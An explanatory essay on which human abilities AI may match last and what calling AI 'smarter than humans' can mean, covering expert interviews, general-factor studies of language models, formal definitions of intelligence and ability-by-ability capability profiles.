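# Which human abilities AI will match last, and what "smarter than humans" means

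## Where the question comes from and what a reader needs to know

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as reasoning, planning, using language and recognising what is in front of them. People most often ask when AI will become smarter than humans, a question that is older than the present technology. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge thought the best answer to whether computers would ever be as smart as humans was probably "Yes, but only briefly", a line Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used to open a chapter on the future of AI.

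Vinge's joke works if ability is a single quantity that rises in machines and at some moment passes the human level. Computers have not developed like that. The research group Epoch AI points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which is hard for people to do in their heads, but took until the 2010s to draw a box around each cat in a photograph as well as people, who find it easy. How hard people find a task is at best a weak guide to how hard it is to automate.

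If AI matches human abilities one at a time, a second question is which ability it will match last, and why. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the leaders of the largest AI companies claim that within a decade AI will outperform people at almost every cognitive task. The second question covers any cognitive tasks that would remain, as well as physical skills, which the claim doesn't address.

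### Models and training

Most leading AI systems are built around a model, a very large mathematical formula that turns one string of data into another. Its behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. These start out random, so the output is at first gibberish. Training adjusts them. The developer's software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and an algorithm changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real next word more probable. The software repeats this over an enormous body of text. Predicting text well requires grammar, many facts and some of the reasoning in the text, so the model learns a good deal of all three as its predictions improve.

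Matt Mahoney, a programmer who wrote early text compressors based on neural networks, was one of the few people who expected such a simple method to work so well. In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) recalls proposing in 1999 that a machine needed only text prediction to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing and tries to tell the machine from a person.

A model trained only to predict makes an awkward assistant, so developers train it further. They give it examples of good answers, collect ratings of its own answers, and adjust its parameters so that it produces more of what the raters preferred. They also set it problems whose results a program can check, such as a calculation with a known answer or code that must pass a test. The same general approach works for images, sound and robot movements if the data is available.

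After training, the developer usually freezes the parameters and releases the model. A user types a request and the model generates a reply piece by piece, often after writing out long reasoning. People call the model an agent when additional software lets it search the web, run programs and work for hours towards a goal. What the model works out during use normally doesn't change its parameters, so unless the software saves notes, the next session starts from the same place as the last.

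The additional software complicates any comparison with people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may not be separable. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a system can count as more intelligent because it has been given a tool, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

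### Abilities, benchmarks and human baselines

A task is a particular piece of work, such as translating a given letter. An ability is a capacity to do many tasks of one kind, including tasks new to the person or machine. Researchers can't observe an ability directly, so they infer it from performance on a selection of tasks. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten such abilities, which they call faculties, ranging from perception and memory to social cognition. They define each faculty by what a system accomplishes, regardless of how.

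People can easily overestimate how much of a task a machine has taken over. In a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo points out that even when a machine seems to do a whole task, people usually take on new supporting jobs so that it can work. For example, factory workers once oiled the new machines, and restaurant customers now enter their own orders on their phones.

Researchers measure abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. The format of the questions can also raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The same system can give very different answers to the same question on two occasions, which is one reason to run a test more than once. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific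 American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that a person who passes the bar exam can probably do other things the exam does not test, but a machine with the same score may not be able to do them.

An AI's score of 70% on a test means little until we know how people do on the same questions. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test under the same conditions, including instructions and access to tools. Whether a system counts as above human level can depend on which group is chosen. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could beat most of that sample at chemistry and still do much worse than a working chemist, so it would be above human level compared with the sample and below it compared with the chemist.

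### How "human-level AI" and "AGI" came into use

The ambition to match the whole range of human ability goes back to AI's early decades. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted machines that would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. His list, which Scientific American reprinted, places manual and social skills alongside reading. "Human-level AI" became a common shorthand for this goal, but the term does not specify which people, which tasks or what conditions.

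Burnell and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to two separate origins. Mark Gubrud used it first, in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term to Ben Goertzel as a book title without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The book's definition requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system had no information about when it was built. Because this definition sets no human standard, a system could in principle meet it while being worse than people at nearly everything. Gubrud's definition would exclude such a system.

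According to Mitchell, the term "AGI" caught on because some researchers felt that their field had narrowed. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess, and these researchers used the term to call colleagues back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School, remembers the term as a put-down that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on narrow problems. She adds that many of the narrow problems, including games, later helped the field advance.

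Common definitions of AGI then lost their connection with the physical world as robots kept struggling to handle objects, Mitchell told Scientific American. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Greasing a car cannot be the last ability AI matches under these later definitions, because they leave out physical tasks. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A company could announce AGI under that wording while several human abilities remained unmatched.

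### What experts told Alexander Kruel

Between 2011 and 2013 Alexander Kruel, who wrote under the name XiXiDu, emailed researchers a questionnaire about the future of AI. He published the replies, most of them on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) preserves the email, in which Kruel described the exercise as an informal interview. He chose people by reputation, by web search and on readers' suggestions, so the answers are not a representative sample of the field. They are still useful because many people argued with the question, which Kruel allowed.

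In the first version of his question, Kruel asked for the years by which there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence". Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, replied that human intelligence has so many facets that Kruel ought to ask about each one separately. He noted that machines were already ahead at chess, calculus and quiz shows. He instead estimated when AI could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, and gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 for the three probabilities. William Uther, another AI researcher, objected that the question treated intelligence as one-dimensional. He wrote that robots could drive cars roughly as well as people but could not clean up a child's messy bedroom.

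Kruel rewrote the question. Around the start of 2012, he was asking when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming favourable politics and economics and no global catastrophe. After a reader objected that machines were unlikely to reach human level in all four at once, he added the words "or better, perhaps unevenly". AI Impacts found in *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) that 20 of the 37 interviewees in the whole series gave a full set of dates.

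| Respondent | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Monica Anderson | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Eray Özkural | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 |
| Pei Wang | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Laurent Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |
| Median of the 20 full answers, from AI Impacts | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |

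Loosemore, who taught at Wells College in New York State, was nearly certain of success by 2025. Korb, of Monash University in Australia, gave it only a 10% chance by 2050 and called the assumption of smooth progress unrealistic. Their ranges do not overlap. The answers differ by centuries and do not all mean the same thing, even though their median looks reasonable. Wang, who builds general-purpose AI systems, said he took "roughly as good as humans" to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, whatever its capabilities. He expected that people would always be better at some tasks and machines at others, because the two differ in hardware, experience and motivation.

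Others rejected the question's terms more firmly. Péter Gács, a theorist of computation, wrote that "history will not answer it in this form". He argued that engineers build machines to enhance and complement what people do, not to compete with them directly, and that machines become better than people at some things as a side effect. He expected these side effects to accumulate until machines had taken over much of what people proudly call creative. He also expected that nobody would concede defeat, because people would come to regard each lost task as unworthy of them.

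Anderson, the founder of a small AI company, gave dates for human-level AI, but when asked about building something substantially better, she questioned what "better" meant. If it meant predicting everyday events significantly better than a person can, her answer was "never", because she thought the world was too complex for extra computing power to help much. Orseau, a researcher on general AI, handled a similar difficulty by splitting his answer according to how many domains were involved. He was certain that AI would vastly outperform people in some domains, but gave it a 50% chance of doing so in many and only a 10% chance in all.

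Several respondents in effect guessed which ability would come last, although Kruel had not asked them to. Michael Dyer, who worked on language processing, thought it much easier to make computers beat people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming than at understanding language. For him, the real question was when computers would understand language as well as people do. He pointed out that Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could not read a child's story and explain why the characters acted as they did. Anderson expected the opposite order. She gave even odds that a program would have a 14-year-old's grasp of language by 2018, eight years before her date for the sciences. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona thought a narrow area of science would be easier than the common sense a home-help robot would need. Leo Pape, a robotics-minded researcher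 in Switzerland, thought human-level intelligence needs a body and expected building it to take at least several hundred years.

Anderson was closer on language. Models that could explain a character's motives were in wide public use by 2023, before AI could do serious mathematical research, though she might well deny that they "truly" understand. Dyer was wrong even though he knew the subject well. He saw correctly how far Watson was from understanding a story, but took that distance as a sign that language would come late.

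As of December 2026, AI ability is very uneven. The strongest models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yet some of the same models guess when they lack a fact, or stop at a first idea where a good researcher would look for a second, and robots are still worse than people at much ordinary manual work. Researchers call this pattern jagged because ability is very high in some areas and low in others, in a way that no person's abilities are. Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for some areas, such as problem solving and perception, but large gaps in the coverage of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking. AI may therefore be furthest behind in an ability that nobody yet measures well.

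## What "smarter than humans" can mean

When people call someone smarter, others usually understand them, because mental abilities go together in people. Someone with good verbal skills also tends to have a better memory, solve spatial puzzles better and think faster, so the word is informative about all of these. It is much less clear whether it is similarly informative about present AI, whose abilities are so uneven.

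### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Across a wide range of mental tests, the average correlation between scores is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

Psychologists summarise these correlations with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain them. The largest is the general factor, or g. If each test score combines one common quantity with something specific to that test, in the same proportions for every test, then the common quantity accounts for a share of the variation equal to the correlation between tests. Correlations just under 0.5 therefore fit the usual finding that g accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in people's scores. The rest concerns particular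 abilities, so "smarter" leaves out a lot of information even when comparing people.

Psychologists agree much more about the correlations than about their cause. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with processing speed or with a network in the brain. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require a single cause. If each test draws on many small mental processes, and some of these are shared between tests, the scores will correlate anyway. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares g with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so a factor analysis of sports results would produce a general factor. But fitness comes from many interdependent things, and even a very fit person can't survive in every environment, such as the surface of Venus.

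### Do AI models have a general factor?

Language models show the same pattern more strongly. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 publicly scored models and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The share was about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which analyses the data behind an index of 39 benchmarks.

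Part of the correlation between scores on different benchmarks arises because developers build each model to beat earlier ones, so later models tend to be better at everything. That would produce correlations even between unrelated abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tested this effect using 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. One component explained 90% of the variation, and 77% after the steady rise in scores over time was removed. The sample is small, but the result suggests that improvement over time isn't the main reason the scores correlate.

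*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in model scores is mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters, which has no equivalent in human test-takers. Size can't be the full explanation either, because the number of parameters accounted for only about a quarter of the differences in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample.

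AI abilities may rise together because developers choose to work on all of them, and this explanation matters most for the order in which AI matches human abilities. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on everything, so a developer who raises it improves the model at every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch found a faint second component in its data that mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. These models were good at long computer tasks and less good at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding at the time. Epoch treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, where an ability that nobody pays to improve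 could stay behind while the general factor keeps rising.

Krakauer also reports that the factor has weakened. It explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% after September 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. The decline may be noise, because the second figure is based on only four models and the share stayed above 90% when he pooled models from all periods on the same tests.

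All of these correlations come from comparing models with other models. They suggest that a model that outperforms others at mathematics will probably outperform them at reading too, but we can't infer that a model with a professor's mathematical ability has a professor's other abilities. Ilić and Gignac point out that people have a general factor at every level of ability, so finding one among AI systems doesn't show whether those systems have reached human level.

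This is how scores can correlate so strongly among models that are commonly called jagged. Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) gives an example. In 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, when a software engineer said he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, several leading chatbots told him to walk.

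### The choices hidden in the word

The meaning of a claim that AI is smarter than humans depends on which humans the speaker means. The comparison could be with the median adult, an expert in the task, the best person alive, or all people working together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes two of the more demanding standards. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any individual "however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves "strong superintelligence" for a system far beyond the combined intellect of humanity.

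The choice of tasks and conditions matters just as much. A system may win if both sides get ten minutes but lose if both get a month. It may do a job as well as a person but at ten times the cost. Even identical conditions can be unfair, because tests written for people contain assumptions about who is taking them. Mitchell's example is the assumption that the test-taker hasn't memorised large parts of the internet.

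Finally, the comparison depends on whether we count one copy of the system or many. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which it can't do with a good engineer, and together they can read a library in an afternoon. But every copy has the same blind spots, so adding copies helps much less with errors than adding people who think differently. It seems fair to compare one copy with one person, or all the copies a company can run with a large organisation, as long as the speaker says which.

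### One system, several verdicts

People can agree on how a system's abilities compare with those of humans and still disagree about whether it is smarter than humans. For example, they could disagree about a hypothetical system that ranks at the 99th percentile of adults in mathematics and factual knowledge, the 95th in writing, the 60th in planning and the 5th in handling objects.

| Rule | Result | Smarter than humans? |
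|---|---|---|
| Average the five percentiles | 71.6, against 50 for the median adult | Yes |
| Count wins against the median adult | Wins four of five | Yes |
| Count wins against someone at the 97th percentile in everything | Wins two of five | No |
| Compare with the best person in each ability | Loses all five | No |
| Judge by the weakest ability | 5th percentile | No |
| Set a task that needs at least median skill in all five | Fails | No |

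An average percentile of 71.6 across abilities does not put the system at the 71.6th percentile of people. Its rank depends on how many people have a higher average, which depends on how strongly the abilities correlate. If they were unrelated, few people would be good at several at once, and only about one adult in twenty would beat the system's average. If they correlate at about 0.5, as mental abilities typically do, about one in five would.

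The average also gives all five abilities the same weight, but someone who runs a warehouse might give more weight to handling objects. If the other four abilities share the rest equally, the system stays above 50 until handling objects carries about 46% of the total. So the favourable result holds for quite a wide range of opinions about what matters, but not all of them.

Percentiles also don't show how large the differences in ability are. A system at the 99th percentile in mathematics might match a good undergraduate or be far better than any living mathematician. A forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nearly all measures of ability share this defect, since they can rank people or systems but can't measure how far apart they are. Somebody who answers six questions out of ten correctly is probably better at mathematics than somebody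 who answers four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. The same goes for IQ and for Epoch's index, where the size of each step comes from the assumptions of the statistical model.

The last rule in the table behaves differently from the averages as the system gets better, because the system passes only when the last ability arrives. Further progress in mathematics doesn't change the result under this rule. If handling objects improves from the 5th percentile to the 50th, the average rises only nine points, to 80.6, but the system goes from failing the combined task to passing it.

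### Two formal definitions

Some researchers have tried to avoid these choices by defining intelligence mathematically. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up how well an agent does in all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

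Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent. The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a coin-guessing game, chess or something far more complicated. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

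The remaining term is the weight. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each additional bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they have seen. IQ tests also favour this preference. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, even though a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

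The definition gives sensible results in some easy cases. Deep Blue scores very low because it can earn rewards in only one fairly complex environment, chess, out of infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher. But Legg and Hutter allow that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the human senses.

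Nobody can calculate the score, because no procedure can find K for every environment. The weights are a worse problem, because an agent's score depends almost completely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, and almost all environments take more (*Intelligence via ultrafilters*, 2019). A program's length also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the idealised computer that runs it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter, who co-invented the measure, proved that for any agent a computer can run, some choice of machine brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. A contrived enough choice would therefore put Deep Blue near the top. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". The definition still helps make the idea precise, but we still have to decide what counts.

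The formula also takes no account of how the agent came by its abilities, and for Chollet that is the main thing. He argues that developers can buy skill at almost any task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. A program that has stored a good response to nearly every situation in a video game will play superbly and learn nothing else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. For a given task, the core of his measure is a fraction:

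generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution must go beyond what practice alone would teach. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, then multiplies the result by the skill reached and the value of the task. He also allows for the different courses of training that could lead to that skill, and averages over a chosen set of tasks. For example, two systems might reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8, both starting with priors of 0.2. If one needed 0.6 units of experience and the other 3.8, the fractions are 1 and 0.2. By this measure, the first is five times as intelligent on that task, although both perform it equally well.

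This makes the percentiles in the invented example nearly irrelevant. If the system needed more practice than a person could get in a thousand lifetimes to reach the 99th percentile in mathematics, that result counts for little. This is a good way to judge whether a machine will cope with something new, but a poor way to judge what it can do today, which is what concerns an employer or a competing mathematician. Chollet's quantities also can't be calculated exactly, since he too builds them from the lengths of shortest programs. Someone still has to choose the tasks and their values, as Chollet openly accepts. He thinks the only sensible scope is the range of tasks that matter to people, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a scale for all possible minds.

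### Is a single scale worth having?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such scale would be merely an artificial composite. Someone could list every kind of task, assign weights and give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but other weights would be about as plausible and give a very different number. Using people as the standard doesn't solve this, because people's abilities are uneven too. Chollet mentions an experiment in which people were very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but at finding the longest route they did worse than a program that simply goes to the farthest remaining point each time.

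Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence". Because it works differently from a human mind, they expect it to combine superhuman performance with mistakes that almost no person would make. They infer that one ridiculous mistake is weak evidence against a system's intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion doesn't show that a person is stupid. A high IQ score is equally weak evidence that a system is intelligent. They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from the human mind's.

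Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but the same flexibility makes them bad at long-term planning. She thinks similar limits apply to machines. They may well apply to any single learner, but a company can build one system that explores and another that plans and have them work together, so these conflicts need not limit the combined system.

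Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, agree that intelligence is not one quantity. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, it may be hard to call either smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, they find it "a little silly" to insist that the siblings are level. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* they add that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet the gap between humans and chimpanzees is obvious.

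They are right about the extreme case. If one system is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, it scores higher under any set of positive weights, so it doesn't matter that the weights are arbitrary. If it is better at two thousand things and worse at one, only a very lopsided set of weights would reverse the order, unless it is enormously worse at that one thing. The invented system is a milder case, and even there, reversing the order required giving one ability out of five nearly half the total weight.

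A definition of "smarter than humans" that counts skills is weak because the count depends on how the skills are divided. Multiplying three-digit numbers and multiplying four-digit numbers could be one skill or two, and with fine enough divisions, a pocket calculator is better than a person at two thousand skills. The one remaining skill may also be something the others depend on. If a system is better than people at two thousand hospital tasks but can't tell when it has made a mistake, someone still needs to check its work on all of them.

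Yudkowsky and Soares's larger argument depends on AI surpassing people at skills of great practical importance, not on the word "smarter", and nothing Chilson and Schwitzgebel say rules this out. A machine could be strange, impossible to place on any scale, and still better than people at research, persuasion and strategy. The two sides disagree more about what will be left to people, which the definition of intelligence can't settle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information only to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. Abilities correlate strongly among models, so one index is a reasonable way to rank this year's systems against last year's, but a bad way to rank them against people.

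### Do people keep changing the definition?

People who are impressed by AI often complain that the standard rises whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the view that most people in 1995 would have called the AI of 2025 humanlike or even superhuman. People treated chess as a test of thinking until Deep Blue's victory in 1997, then gave it less weight. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 and got little news coverage. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that once a machine has an ability, people dismiss that ability as mechanical to keep humans special. Péter Gács predicted much the same when Kruel interviewed him.

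Vanity surely played some part when people stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence, but they were also right to stop. They had treated it as one because they expected anything that played chess well to be able to do much else, and Deep Blue showed that this isn't true of machines. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules had changed, Kasparov would still have been formidable, while Deep Blue would have been useless until engineers rebuilt it. When a machine passes a test but lacks what the test was supposed to indicate, it makes sense to find a better test.

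The complaint is stronger when the machine has those other abilities and the critic moves on to the next gap. According to Metz, many of the weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone by April 2026. A critic who names a new weakness every year may be making excuses or accurately describing a jagged system as its gaps fill in. We can tell which only if the critic said beforehand which abilities mattered, what level would count and whom the machine had to match.

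Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend partly on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has done so. If the panel applies the definition in OpenAI's charter, it will have to decide which humans a system must outperform, how to count economically valuable work, and whether a system that does the work better than humans but at ten times the price counts as AGI.

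## Scoring AI against people, ability by ability

A capability profile scores each ability separately, before anyone decides how much each should count. The experts who may one day have to rule on whether OpenAI has built AGI could start from one. Researchers have published several since 2025. They mostly agree on what AI does best but not on what it does worst, partly because each group left out an ability that another group found to be weak.

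### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of an educated person. To make this testable, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which they regard as the best-supported account of human mental abilities. The theory draws on about a century of factor analyses of mental tests. It arranges abilities in layers, with the general factor g at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as finding a path through a maze below each broad one. By the 2000s, publishers had used the theory to revise almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals.

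Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, deliberately leaving out physical skills. They gave each ability 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. They describe the tasks and give examples but don't fix a set of questions, so anyone can test a model with the best questions available at the time and judge the answers. One commonsense question asks whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. To check whether a model invents facts, an examiner can ask how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never happened. To check long-term memory, the examiner can come back the next day and ask how the user's draft novel ended.

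| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding underlying rules, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Images, video and sound |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
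| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mostly invented facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Mostly perception and visual reasoning |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, voice, rhythm and music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

A model can't earn more than 10 points for an ability, however far it surpasses people. GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates much faster than any person, but that earned it only 3 points for speed. The other seven speed tests involve tasks such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer.

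GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, with most of the gain in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It did not improve in speed or in either kind of long-term memory. Both models scored zero for storing new memories, since their parameters do not change after training. At least 16 of the 43 points GPT-5 lost were for handling images or sound.

The profile may count some of these weaknesses twice. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, reviewed the gaps with the writer Laura Hiscott in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They report that models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test that involves completing patterns of shapes. Given the same problems as text, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer also found that enlarging a visual puzzle made models much worse at it, although the logic stayed the same. So poor vision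 may explain most of the reasoning points GPT-5 lost.

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except the one in long-term memory storage. They thought closing that gap would take a breakthrough about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

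Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026. The scores therefore show how AI changed between 2023 and 2025, but they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### Weights, weak links and tools

The total depends on weighting every ability equally, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. If long-term storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to 44%. If speed were dropped, it would rise to 60%. One reason to drop speed is that it depends partly on hardware and the network, which is why Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave it out of their list of faculties and would measure it separately.

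An average can also hide a complete failure. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Khoja and Hiscott suggest that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest ability. Taken literally, that would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero, which seems wrong for two models so far apart. A weak ability limits a system only on tasks that need it. A system that forgets everything by the next day can still translate a letter, but it would be a much worse assistant over a year.

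Developers can often work around a weak ability. They make up for missing long-term memory by giving the model a huge amount of text at the start of each session, and they reduce invented facts by letting it search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", which they think give a brittle illusion of generality. They also think long inputs are expensive to process and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

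Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its tools, asking how well it keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. A system that kept excellent notes could therefore do well on memory under their approach, while Hendrycks and colleagues would regard the notes as a contortion. Burnell and colleagues also illustrate a problem with testing with tools. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its searching rather than its memory.

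Seemingly minor software around a model can change its score a lot. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the test, describes how the model kept notes in a compact algebraic notation and built its own tools as it played. GPT-5's profile showed a zero for inferring unstated rules from feedback, which probably no longer holds for the best models.

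### Testing people on the same tasks

We can't tell from a score of 57% how many adults would do better. A full score represents someone highly proficient in all ten abilities, which is more than a university degree implies, and presumably few people would get one. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier attempts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

Burnell and colleagues propose giving a representative sample of adults the same tests as the AI, then scoring the AI on each faculty by the percentage of the sample it outperforms. Eight of the ten faculties are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and the ability to switch between ways of thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues also want each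 faculty tested with several question formats, developers to have no access to the questions in advance, and an independent party to check both the tests and the results.

They describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as likely to perform well in many real situations. Most people would fail this standard. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about the usual figure for mental tests, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. A system could therefore fall short of "human level" in this sense and still have a better profile than most of the people it is compared with.

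The profiles Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 describe invented systems, because five of the ten faculties, including metacognition and executive functions, had no good tests. The same month, they announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those five.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of the winners, who writes as zxsimon, describes an entry made up of simple turn-based games that test executive functions. In one set, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm, and the goal changes halfway through. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, put five days into a farm it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. In the other set, the player must work out which creatures beat which. Five people found these games trivial, but several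 models struggled.

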